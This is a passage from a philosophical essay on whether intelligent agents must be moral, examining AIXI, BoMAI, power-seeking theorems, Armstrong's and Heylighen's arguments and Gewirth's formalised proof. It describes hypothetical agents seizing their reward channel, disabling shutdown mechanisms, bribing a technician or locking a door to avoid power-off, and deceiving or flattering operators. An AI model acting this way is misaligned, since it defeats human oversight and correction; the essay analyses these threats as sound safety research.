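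The sharpest dispute is over whether trained agents seek reward at all. Two AI researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, argue that rewarding a system shapes what it does without making reward its goal. They point out that humans don't organise their lives around getting as much dopamine as possible. Cohen replies that people have innate desires that no reward taught them, so they are a poor guide to an agent that learns only from reward. He also imagines an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to form ideas about what earns reward and test them, which looks very much like seeking reward. But an agent can predict that something would be rewarding without wanting it. For example, a monk may be sure that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuse it because it would change what he cares about.

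Cohen's reply seems good for agents that must keep learning what counts as success, but weaker for agents that have already acquired other goals. The dispute matters a lot for predicting real systems, but it doesn't affect AIXI because AIXI's equation contains no goal other than reward.

The fourth assumption fails if the agent stops seeing its rewards, because no test could then distinguish the hypotheses. Cohen thinks such an agent would act on both at once, guarding a sheet of paper in front of the camera while also putting vast resources into improving the world to raise the number on the box. He gives a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to his argument would happen to break at least one of the assumptions. He calls this figure optimistic, but it is a personal estimate that nobody has a good way to check.

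The argument also applies only to agents that plan over the long term and have to learn their goal from a signal. A program that just imitates people isn't such an agent, and Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

### An agent that learns to leave the world alone

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a generally intelligent agent that has no desire for power, so that desire does not come from intelligence itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic AI.

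BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It acts in short episodes and plans only for the reward in the current one. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world before the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it plans for. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase that reward, even if BoMAI can work out how to do it.

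A second person, the mentor, helps it to explore. At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how much information it expects to gain if the mentor chooses its actions, and lets the mentor choose them with a probability proportional to that amount, capped at 1. Its uncertainty is finite at the start, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability falls towards zero. Cohen and his colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, whatever task the operator rewards. They expect it to do far better, but haven't proved it.

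BoMAI acts on what it believes, so the sealed room doesn't by itself guarantee that it won't try to interfere with the outside world. A false hypothesis could fit all its past rewards and still imply that events outside the room affect its reward. BoMAI's prior therefore penalises hypotheses for the memory they need. Assuming, roughly, that such false hypotheses need more memory than the true one, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually learns that outside interference has no effect on its reward. They tested this assumption empirically but did not prove it.

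The design gives up a good deal in exchange:

- BoMAI can't pursue a project that takes longer than one episode, except where the operator rewards each stage.
- It can't act outside the room, so it can offer a plan for treating cancer but can't carry one out.
- The safety result holds only in the limit, and says little about how BoMAI behaves early on.
- Like AIXI, it is far too demanding to run.

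The argument also doesn't cover what happens inside the room. BoMAI has the usual reason to flatter or deceive the operator, who sits there typing in the rewards. In his essay, Cohen says the room would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly" and doubts that many developers would choose it unless the law required it.

BoMAI shows that, at least in theory, an agent can have general intelligence without pursuing power. But it is no more moral than AIXI. If the operator leaves and follows its advice with terrible results, those results don't affect its reward because they come after the episode ends.

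### How wide is a "wide range of goals"?

Bostrom's thesis also covers agents that don't seek reward, and philosophers have been sceptical of this wider claim. Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. In a simple example, an agent can stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue and then choose between B and C. B or C comes first in four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes, so an agent with a randomly chosen ranking has a two-thirds chance of wanting to continue. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this sort in 2021. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) use a different model, which divides the universe into regions. They show that an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region will usually have a reason to strip it for resources to use elsewhere.

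Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent theorems and applies them to both models. He targets the argument that agents with a wide variety of goals would disempower humanity. The small example falls far short of that conclusion. Continuing gives the agent an extra option, but nobody loses anything when it continues. The calculation also treats all six rankings as equally likely, whereas designers who want an agent that stops when told will train it to rank A first. They may fail, but we can't learn how often by counting rankings.

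In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds three biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. Keeping its desires is on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items, such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

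Tarsney gives a partial reply in his paper on power-seeking. He agrees that the thesis may not predict much, since we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A concert hall, for example, would be more useful to a pianist than to a surgeon. But this is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Bostrom had a similar case in mind when he described a superintelligence without serious rivals.

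These criticisms weaken the argument about AIXI less, because that argument doesn't involve random goals. AIXI's final goal is always a high total reward through the same channel, however the reward-giver distributes rewards, so controlling that channel is useful to it. "Almost any reward" means almost any rule for handing out rewards, which is a much narrower range than almost any goal.

### Shared means and other people's interests

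If every long-lived AIXI did protect itself, gather resources and secure its reward, a defender of the necessity claim might call that a kind of morality. Ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves, is an established position in philosophy, and an egoist could say that AIXI acts as this view prescribes.

But the agents would share less than it seems. "Protect yourself" refers to a different machine each time, so two AIXIs that follow the rule may fight over the same electricity. Two candidates who both want to win an election share a desire only in this limited sense. And most people who expect intelligence to bring morality expect it to bring some concern for others, which made the idea reassuring.

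None of the shared means gives AIXI a concern for other people. If two plans have exactly the same expected reward, AIXI is indifferent between them, even if one causes a million people great pain. If the painful plan brings a billionth more expected reward, AIXI prefers it. Other people affect its calculation only by raising or lowering its reward, so their interests matter to it only as far as they are useful. Cooperation can certainly increase its reward, and Bostrom grants that somebody might set things up so that an agent best serves its goal by promoting human welfare. But he says that if an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi came to expect more digits without us, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

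One of the shared means, keeping one's final goal, even counts against the reflection version of the necessity claim. If Dung's paperclip maximiser foresaw that moral reflection would change its final goal, it would have a good reason to avoid that reflection.

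## From an uncomputable ideal to a program of human-level intelligence

The necessity claim is about programs that can run, and AIXI cannot run. A defender could therefore accept that an agent with unlimited computing power can have almost any goal, and still hold that every agent that has to economise ends up with the same morality. There are three results that might answer this defender:

- An amoral program of human-level intelligence is *possible*: at least one finite program fits the description, whether or not anybody could find it.
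- Such a program is *buildable*: people could produce one by some method.
- Such a program is *likely*: the methods that developers use now would tend to produce one.

The definitional version of the claim is false if an artificial general intelligence without the particular morality is possible, and the construction version is false if one can be built. Neither refutation requires showing that such a system is likely, though likelihood matters most to anyone who has to live with the results.

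### AIXI with a time limit

Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI himself. AIXI*tl* considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computing steps to choose each action. Hutter compares the basic idea to monkeys at typewriters: run all the programs and use the best output. The difficulty is to tell which output is best, because a program's true expected reward is itself uncomputable. His solution is to make every program output an estimate of its future reward along with its action, and to admit only programs that provably never overestimate. The agent works as follows:

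1. Before its first action, it writes out every string of a fixed length and checks which of them are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and discards any that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If one takes longer than $t$, the agent stops it and sets its estimate to 0.
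4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate, receives a percept and returns to the third stage.

In the toy case with two reward-givers, the highest valid estimate of expected total reward is 66.7 for a program that always helps and 99.7 for one that learns from the first reward. An estimate of 100 would be too high, so it could not be proved valid. AIXI*tl* therefore follows the program that learns, and helps. If the first reward is 0, the highest valid estimate for the other 99 steps is 0 for the program that always helps and 99 for a program that harms, so the agent harms from then on.

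Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any program within the same limits whose reward claims have a short enough proof, if we measure intelligence by the reward claimed. The computation time for each action is of the order of $2^l\cdot t$. A length limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allows about $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action, and the search for proofs beforehand would typically take much longer. Hutter says that a direct implementation would work, at best, in toy environments. He also points out that a good program might be unable to justify its choices, and that a program might have to continue another's plan, like a chess player who takes over somebody else's game.

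Unlike AIXI, AIXI*tl* is computable, and its construction doesn't depend on a particular goal. A designer could replace the sum of rewards with any other computable, non-negative score for finite histories. But the theorem shows only that AIXI*tl* matches the best program within its limits, and that program may not be very capable. A defender of the claim that general intelligence requires a particular morality could say that all the human-level programs within those limits are moral, and that they would give poor advice on how to harm people. AIXI*tl* would then be bad at earning reward from a cruel reward-giver. Hutter's proof doesn't exclude this, because AIXI*tl* gets its abilities from programs that the proof doesn't describe.

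### An agent that learned Pacman

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. It replaced both halves of the equation with something that needs less computation. The agent weighs a large family of prediction trees rather than every program, and gives simpler trees more weight. Each tree predicts the next bit from at most about the last 96 bits of the agent's history. To plan, the agent samples some possible futures and looks further along the promising ones. In the paper's version of Pacman, each step has 4 possible actions and 65,536 possible observations, so a complete search just four steps ahead would cover about $5\times10^{21}$ sequences, whereas the agent sampled 500.

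They tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one (a penalty of 100) and gold behind the other (a reward of 10). It can listen, for a penalty of 1, and will hear the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Another was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18 of a chip per round. The agent came close to that after five million steps. It needed half a million steps to play tic-tac-toe well against an opponent who moved at random. In Pacman, where it could sense only what was nearby or in its line of sight, it learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to flee from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

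Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound. Working out properly when to explore also took too much computation, so they made it act randomly at times. An agent this limited can't refute a claim about human-level intelligence, and it is now mainly of historical interest. But it does show that a drastic approximation of AIXI can still keep its goals separate from its methods of learning and planning. Apart from a few settings, these methods were the same in all nine problems, and only the rewards determined what the agent tried to do. If Pacman had rewarded being caught by ghosts, the same program would presumably have learned to get caught.

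### Armstrong's impossible designer

Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to finite ones with a thought experiment. *General purpose intelligence* imagines an agent like AIXI, with impossible resources and some goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. The result would be a highly intelligent finite agent that pursues G. It doesn't matter that the designer can't exist, because only the design has to be possible.

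The argument assumes that the designer succeeds. An unlimited designer would find the best finite agent for G, but that agent might still pursue G poorly. Hutter's discussion of encryption shows how this could happen. AIXI would need very little data to learn to read messages encrypted with RSA, a common method whose security depends on how hard it is to factorise large numbers. The decryption rule is short, and AIXI can ignore the impractical amount of time needed to follow it, but a finite agent can't. So the best finite agent may lack an ability that AIXI has, and a defender of the necessity claim can argue that the competent pursuit of immoral goals is another such ability.

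Armstrong replies that this is a very strong claim. Anyone who makes it about a goal G must also hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a powerful motive would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. He admits that most of these claims follow from the denial that such an agent can exist, so they make the denial more striking without adding evidence against it.

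One item on his list, a society, does add evidence. He counts a society as an algorithm too, so the defender must hold that no well-resourced society could achieve G even if its members badly wanted to. Societies are known to have organised conquest and slavery efficiently, whereas no fast method for factorising large numbers has been seen. The main weakness of this example is that a society may pursue conquest and slavery as a means to wealth or safety. It is therefore better evidence that groups of intelligent agents can be good at doing terrible things than that they can have them as final goals.

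The finite agent that best achieves G also need not have G as its own final goal. A designer who wants paperclips might get more of them from a machine whose only goal is a high reading on a well-protected counter, because a reading is easier to check. Such a machine would be no more moral than one whose goal was paperclips, so this gap in the argument gives little support to the necessity claim.

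### Building on human goals

For agents that people could actually build, Armstrong argues that if at least one human has had a certain goal, and we can build human-level AI at all, then we could build one with a similar goal. The clearest example is whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. A copy of an unscrupulous person would be a program with human-level intelligence and no scruples. Very high intelligence doesn't seem to change this much. Armstrong's examples of scientists include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. This hand-picked list can't show that intelligence and ethics are unrelated, and Armstrong treats it only as a hint, but Ishii's case does show that a capable scientist can do such things.

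This seems to be the most persuasive part of Armstrong's case, and it doesn't depend on AIXI. It assumes that software could reproduce whatever makes a brain intelligent, which nobody has demonstrated for a human brain. But a defender of the claim who rejects emulation still needs to explain why programs would have to be moral when people with the same abilities don't have to be.

To reach goals that no human has had, Armstrong suggests various tricks, which need stronger assumptions:

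- Take a charity worker who is devoted to saving the lives of people he never meets, and replace "saving lives" in his mind with "maximising the number of paperclips". This assumes that the goal is a separate part that somebody could find and replace. Armstrong calls the idea speculative.
- Build an AI that wants above all to survive, and attach a simple mechanism that erases it if it makes too little progress towards G. This assumes that the mechanism can measure progress. The AI's final goal is still survival, so it has a reason to fool or disable the mechanism.
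- Promise a benevolent AI something wonderful if it works towards G for a day, switch it off before the reward is due, and start again with a fresh copy. This assumes that the copies don't see through the trick, and that they would agree to serve G at all.

Armstrong's argument about superintelligence relies on an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a certain policy would lead to. Suppose somebody attaches one to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks the Oracle what each option would lead to and picks the one that serves G best, so the combination is a superintelligent agent with goal G. If no superintelligent agent could have goal G, nobody could build such an Oracle. Armstrong finds that hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

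The Oracle has to answer whoever asks, and one with scruples might refuse or mislead. But a single Oracle willing to answer would be enough, so a defender of the claim must say that nobody could build a skilled predictor without also giving it scruples about who benefits from its predictions. A more practical problem is that the human-level partner has to think of the right questions. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans, and asking about a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. The Oracle would therefore have to suggest plans as well, which would make it a more active participant but wouldn't give it a morality.

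In the early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says that people who can build human-level AIs could build them "with any goal". In the published version, he claims only "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" and concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build. He doesn't need "any goal" to counter the necessity claim, since a single buildable agent without the morality would refute it.

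### When goals shape knowledge

Armstrong's charity worker keeps his skills when somebody changes his goal. A real agent may or may not keep its skills, depending on how it acquired them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy does not account for the agent's own computation. A finite agent has to use computation to read its observations, choose what to calculate and decide which results to keep. The agent's goal affects which calculations are worth doing, so it can also affect what the agent knows.

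U-Tree, one of the rival programs that Veness and colleagues tested, sorts the situations it has been in into categories, and divides a category further only where this seems to help it predict future reward. If it gets its reward for finding cheese in a maze, it has no reason to distinguish two corridors that are equally useful for reaching the cheese. If somebody then rewards it for reaching one of those corridors, it has to redraw its categories. The Monte Carlo agent tries to predict everything it observes, whether or not it matters for reward, so more of its knowledge would remain useful after a change of goal. But U-Tree has fewer quantities to estimate, which can make it learn much faster. It seems possible to keep knowledge independent of goals, but doing so can slow learning.

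Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a much more general argument of this kind. In living things, he says, perception involves evaluation. A bitter taste is both unpleasant and an implicit prediction that the food will make you ill. Values act as "relevance filters" that pick out the few features of a situation that deserve attention. An agent without such filters runs into the frame problem, which Heylighen describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. Even a chess game, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some $4\times10^{88}$ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

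Heylighen concludes that a machine with one rigid goal and a separate, neutral intelligence would be overwhelmed by the possibilities. In his view, organisms avoid this because they evolved many partial values that often conflict, so that hunger can give way to fear when a twig cracks. Language models avoid it by learning which continuations are plausible from human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge. He thinks a single-minded paperclip maximiser would be less intelligent than either, because it would lack the filters that intelligence needs.

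Heylighen is right that exhaustive search is hopeless, and AIXI is the most extreme case of it. But an agent can use a single goal to filter for relevance. An agent that wants only to make paperclips can attend to steel and ignore poetry, and chess programs cope with the many possible sequences of moves while trying only to win. Heylighen answers that such methods depend on knowledge of a particular problem and don't carry over to others. The Monte Carlo agent is slight evidence against him, because the same sampling method handled nine different problems while maximising a single sum of rewards. The problems were tiny, though, and his point about the open world may still be correct.

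If it is, an efficient AGI would probably have a mixture of preferences, some held for their own sake, instead of a single goal. That would be a serious problem for the idea that a finished mind can be given a new goal. It would lend less support to the necessity claim, because Heylighen counts any systematic preference as a value, even a liking for shiny objects. The frame problem would also affect a machine that only maximised human welfare as badly as one that maximised paperclips.

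Heylighen thinks that language models absorb ethical values. But he also says that their goals come from their users, who may be terrorists or criminals, and that developers therefore need to train the models to refuse some requests. He accepts that people may get round these safeguards. If a criminal can use a program's intelligence to plan a crime, that intelligence can serve an immoral goal, even if the program would not have chosen the goal itself.

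### An agent inside its world

AIXI also differs from any real machine in that the world can send it symbols but can't alter the mechanism that chooses its actions. A real machine is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world, so a fire or a careless technician can change how it thinks. AIXI can't represent this accurately, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains an exact model of AIXI. It also plans on the assumption that the same calculation will choose every later action. AIXI could learn that a blow to its robot body stops the rewards or jams an arm, but it couldn't plan for a blow that made it reason badly.

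In 2003 Hutter pointed out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it has learned to recharge. He concluded that an autonomous robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to keep itself going. Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and internal rewards that depend on the condition of their organs, and humans also have years of protected childhood. In 2012 Hutter still listed it as an open question whether an agent could learn self-preservation or parts of it had to be innate.

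Even if human-level intelligence required years of dependence on others, it wouldn't require a particular morality, because carers can pass on very different moralities, or a contempt for morality. Hutter also thinks robot designers can choose from the same variety of solutions as nature, including reflexes, so a robot may not need a childhood. A program in a data centre doesn't even have to find its own electricity. An autonomous robot does need some concern for its own hardware, but a robot that delivers bombs needs this as much as one that delivers medicine.

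### Possible, buildable, likely

Neither objection much weakens the conclusion that an amoral program of human-level intelligence is possible. Embeddedness means that such a program can't simply be a smaller AIXI, and Heylighen's argument suggests that it would have more than one goal, but neither is a reason to think those goals must be moral. The evidence for the conclusion is still indirect, and most of it comes from the human case, because the arguments from AIXI*tl* and the impossible designer both assume that some efficient amoral program exists.

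Whether designers can build such a program depends on the method they use. If goals and knowledge develop together, they can't expect to change a finished AGI's goal and keep all its abilities. Armstrong's surgery on the charity worker would then fail, or at least do a lot of damage. But designers could still train a new agent towards a different goal from the beginning. U-Tree's knowledge is closely tied to its reward, yet it learned to do well on most of the small problems that Veness and colleagues set it. To rule this out for AGI, a defender of the claim would need to show that training towards any amoral goal must stall below human level.

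The objections matter most when judging which AGIs are likely to be built. Armstrong himself says that a specific team, with specific methods and goals in mind, will build the first AIs, and that its methods will probably aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. If Heylighen is right about what programs absorb from human writing, amoral AGIs could be much rarer in practice than the number of possible goals suggests. How common they would be depends on the particular training methods used, and can't be determined from AIXI or Armstrong's thought experiments.

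## The argument that rational agency commits an agent to morality

A Kantian would say that any machine that acts for reasons has already committed itself to certain principles, including moral ones, however its developers trained it. This is probably the most ambitious defence of the necessity claim, because it starts from agency alone.

### Kant and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles people act on. A maxim includes the purpose of the action, as in "when I need money, I'll borrow it and promise to repay it, knowing that I won't". *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which allows people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. The borrower's maxim fails this test. If everybody short of money made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his own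 promise would no longer get him a loan. Kant regards this as a failure of reason because he thinks a principle of action must be one that every rational being could adopt.

The borrower can answer that his promise works because not everybody makes such promises. He wants an exception for himself, which is unfair but not obviously irrational. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns Kant's test into a formal logic for AI agents, but it holds that people must supply such agents with moral axioms and methods for reasoning from them. In that project, people have to build the test into an intelligent program, which doesn't already have it.

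The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that agents can't avoid the test because they can reflect. An animal simply acts on its desires, she thinks, while a person can notice a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. In her example, a lawyer whose rich client left his money to medical research finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. The lawyer disapproves of injustice, but she believes this is only because unjust acts usually have bad effects, and suppressing the later will would have good ones. So she is inclined to suppress it because that would be useful. But she can also ask why usefulness is a reason, and she can question the answer too.

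Korsgaard answers that people judge their desires in the light of a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as "lawyer" or "mother". A person can give up a particular identity but will always need some identity in order to have reasons. Korsgaard calls this our humanity. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, she concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". To extend this to other people's humanity, she argues that reasons can't be private, much as Wittgenstein argued that a language can't be.

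Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes Korsgaard's short version of the first part of the argument: we take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. But medicine is important to a patient because he is ill, and he doesn't have to value his illness. Korsgaard could reply that the patient can hope to lose his illness, while he can't set aside his humanity and still decide anything. That shows that he needs his humanity, but not that he must respect it. And even if he must value his own humanity, a miser values his own money without valuing anyone else's. The case for morality therefore has to rest mostly on the claim that reasons can't be private, and an agent can apparently pursue its goals without accepting that claim.

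### Gewirth's argument, line by line

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, set out an argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) whose steps are easier to examine. Each line states what an agent must accept from its own point of view. Gewirth can therefore address someone with no moral beliefs, such as a thief who plans to steal a painting and lock the museum guard in a cupboard. In condensed form, the argument is:

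1. *I act for a purpose.* The thief has chosen to get the painting. This makes him what Gewirth calls a prospective purposive agent.
2. *My purpose is good.* This means only that the thief values the painting enough to act.
3. *My freedom and well-being are necessary for any purpose.* If he were in prison or too ill to move, he couldn't get this painting or much else. So he must regard his freedom and well-being as necessary goods, whatever else he wants.
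4. *I have a right to them.* He must have them, so he must hold that other people ought not to take them away. Otherwise he would be accepting the loss of something that he has just said he must have.
5. *I have this right because I am an agent.* The claim rests on what he needs in order to act, and not on his name or his talents.
6. *Every agent has this right.* If being an agent is enough in his case, it is enough in the guard's case too.

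The thief therefore contradicts himself when he locks up the guard. Gewirth calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people they affect as well as their own.

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) says that the full argument takes 380 pages, and he collects some of the reactions to it. One admirer felt "caught in an ever-tightening net". A critic, Kai Nielsen, was so sure the thesis was false that he thought the only task left was to find the mistake. Beyleveld (1991) thought that philosophers resisted the argument mainly because they misunderstood it, so he reconstructed it and tested every published criticism against his version.

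The step to the fourth line looks the weakest. Gewirth argues that the thief can't consistently hold that he must have his freedom while accepting that others may take it. But "must" here expresses a need, and "may" only denies that others have a duty not to take it, so he can accept both. In chess, White needs a safe king for any plan, so she ought to protect it as a matter of good play. It doesn't follow that Black ought to leave it alone, and White doesn't contradict herself by expecting an attack. The thief can likewise accept that he must stay free to get what he wants and that the police must catch him to get what they want.

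The fifth line matters if machines become more intelligent than people. A machine could then claim a right to freedom because of its superior intelligence, and people would have no such right on that basis. Gewirth answers that the machine would have to admit that it would lack this right if it were less intelligent, although it would need its freedom just as much. But a machine that really thought rights came from intelligence could admit this without contradicting itself.

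### What the computer checked

Kornai called for somebody to turn the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did so in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), using Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs and checking each inference. Their first version proved that every agent must accept that it has a right to freedom and well-being. In April 2019, they added the stronger theorem that, from every agent's standpoint, every agent has this right.

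Because the reference of "I" depends on who is speaking, they used a logic by the philosopher David Kaplan in which a sentence is valid if it is true no matter who says it or where, as "I am here now" is. This suits Gewirth's argument, whose lines are supposed to hold for any agent who considers them.

His stated premises were not enough, so they had to add several:

| Premise | Source |
| --- | --- |
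| If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being | Gewirth |
| Being an agent is essential to any individual that is one | Added |
| If something is possible and is good for an agent by definition, it ought to be so | Added |
| Freedom and well-being are possible for everyone but guaranteed to no one | Added |
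| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to Gewirth's wording |
| Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible in the actual situation | Added |

The premise about what is good by definition does the most to get from needs to rights. In a slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\Diamond\varphi\;\rightarrow\;O\big(\varphi\mid\Box^{D}\,\mathrm{Good}(a,\varphi)\big).$$

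$\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is possible, and $O(\varphi\mid\sigma)$ means that $\varphi$ ought to be so, given $\sigma$. The symbol $\Box^{D}$ marks what is true whoever is speaking, which is what "by definition" means in the table. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this premise the weakest they could find that made the proof work. Without $\Box^{D}$, the premise would imply that anything possible that an agent valued ought to happen, which they agree would make the proof less credible.

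A claim right also has a formal definition. Agent $a$ has a right to $\varphi$ if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with $a$'s having it:

$$\mathrm{RightTo}(a,\varphi)\;:=\;O\big(\forall b\;\neg\,\mathrm{InterferesWith}(b,\varphi(a))\big).$$

The crucial part of the proof derives the thief's right to freedom from his need for it. He needs freedom for every purpose, so it is good for him by definition. Therefore he ought to have it, and so it ought to be possible for him to have it. By the premise about interference, this is possible if and only if nobody interferes. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which is what it means for him to have a right.

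The symbol $O$ applies to a state of affairs and does not record whose "ought" it is. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the added obligation as instrumental, meaning that it serves the agent's own purposes, but by the end of the proof it has become everyone else's duty. In the chess example, this would turn "White ought to keep her king safe" into "White's king ought to be safe", and then into "nobody ought to attack it". A logic that recorded whose purposes each "ought" served would presumably need another premise to derive a duty for everyone else, and an amoral agent would have no obvious reason to accept that premise.

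Taken literally, the premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a disease makes somebody's well-being impossible, some individual is interfering with that well-being.

A proof checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so it would also accept "All cats are green; Nyx is a cat; so Nyx is green". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program that searches for situations in which the premises are all true, and it found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. This shows that the premises don't contradict one another, but not that they are true of any real agent. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory or to assess it against its rivals.

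The formalisation is still useful to both sides, because defenders can now answer the charge that the argument is too vague to be valid, and doubters can point to the particular premise they reject. Gewirth wanted to show that an agent who rejects the principle contradicts itself. As far as the proof shows, such an agent can avoid contradiction by also rejecting the added premise about what ought to be so. A defender could say that this premise is part of what "agent" or "good" means, since Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present their axioms as explications of concepts. But then the argument starts to look like the definitional version of the necessity claim, which puts the moral content in the definition of agency.

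### Kornai's bound on machines

Kornai wants to use Gewirth's argument to keep AGI from threatening humanity. He models this approach on the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which limits every possible machine, whatever its goal or intelligence. He thinks physical safeguards could never be reliable enough, because his safety target is at most one error in $10^{64}$ logical operations and physicists know most physical constants to only 9 or 10 digits. A short, thoroughly checked proof might be more reliable.

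Kornai says that if Gewirth's argument is free of errors, it is binding "irrespective of the utility function of the agent". It would then override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for any AGI that could follow the argument. Kornai doesn't expect it to make machines benevolent or to preserve everything people value. He thinks it would give them a rule much like "first, do no harm", which is less than most people mean by a morality but could be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

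The comparison with geometry fails in an important respect, because a machine that tries to lock up a guard may well succeed, while one that tries to square the circle will not. If Gewirth is right, the first machine will have contradicted itself, but his theorem limits only what an agent can consistently accept. It therefore limits an agent's conduct only if the agent acts consistently. Kornai acknowledges this problem. He describes the pain of contradiction as "relatively mild" and observes that people live in contradiction with themselves all the time, for instance whenever they eat cheesecake that they know they shouldn't.

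Kornai also worries that an AGI might not recognise humans as agents. People poison termites with few qualms, and have often denied other people rights by declaring them subhuman. The formal proof doesn't address this worry. It assumes that being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is an agent from everyone else's. A real machine would still have to work out which things around it are agents, and could get this wrong. Kornai suggests building in the ability to recognise agents, or trying to prove that every agent ought to acquire it.

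Some intelligent agents might also never follow the argument. Kornai's example is Attila the Hun, who was good at achieving his goals but would probably not have had the patience to read 380 pages of philosophy. Kornai's proposed remedy depends on an unproved theorem that any system of logic that can prove more than a certain basic system also proves Gewirth's principle. He argues that if this is true, machines that accepted the principle would have an evolutionary advantage and would restrain the rest, though he admits that this is speculative. Even if the theorem were proved, a machine could use the stronger logic for engineering and ignore what it implies about rights.

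In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) discuss the gap between proving that something is right and doing it. They expect that training an AGI to share human values may wear off as it develops, whereas its rationality can only increase, so they would rather tie its ethics to its reasoning. But they acknowledge what they call Hume's problem. If one part of an AGI maximises a utility function and another proves theorems, which one decides when they disagree? In people, the answer varies. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because the older parts of the brain take over, yet people do volunteer for dangerous missions on principle.

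Kornai and colleagues don't claim to know the answer. They propose trying different designs in a sealed environment where the only outside tool a program can use is a theorem prover. The plan is sensible, but it weakens the argument from agency as support for the necessity claim. If designers can choose which part of a program makes the final decision, they could build one that proved Gewirth's principle and went on maximising paperclips.

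### Running the argument on AIXI

AIXI satisfies the first three lines, at least loosely. It acts to obtain reward and prefers futures with more of it. Unless its rewards are all negative, it usually needs to keep acting to get them, so it behaves as if its freedom were necessary.

Nothing in AIXI corresponds to the fourth line. If a technician is about to cut the power, AIXI predicts that its rewards will stop and takes whatever action has the highest expected total reward. It might bribe the technician or lock the door, or do nothing if no countermeasure would raise that total. But its equation contains no judgement that the technician *ought* not to cut the power. A chess program can likewise predict the loss of its queen without any judgement that the capture would be wrong. Since AIXI never claims a right for itself, there is no right to extend to the technician in the fifth and sixth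 lines.

AIXI would print "I have a right to my freedom" if that increased its expected reward. Suppose one listener gives a reward of 1 for hearing that every agent has a right to freedom, and another gives 1 for hearing that machines have this right and people don't. AIXI would make both statements and get 2, while an agent that refused to contradict itself would get 1. If the listeners discovered the contradiction and stopped giving rewards, AIXI would become consistent, but only to protect its reward.

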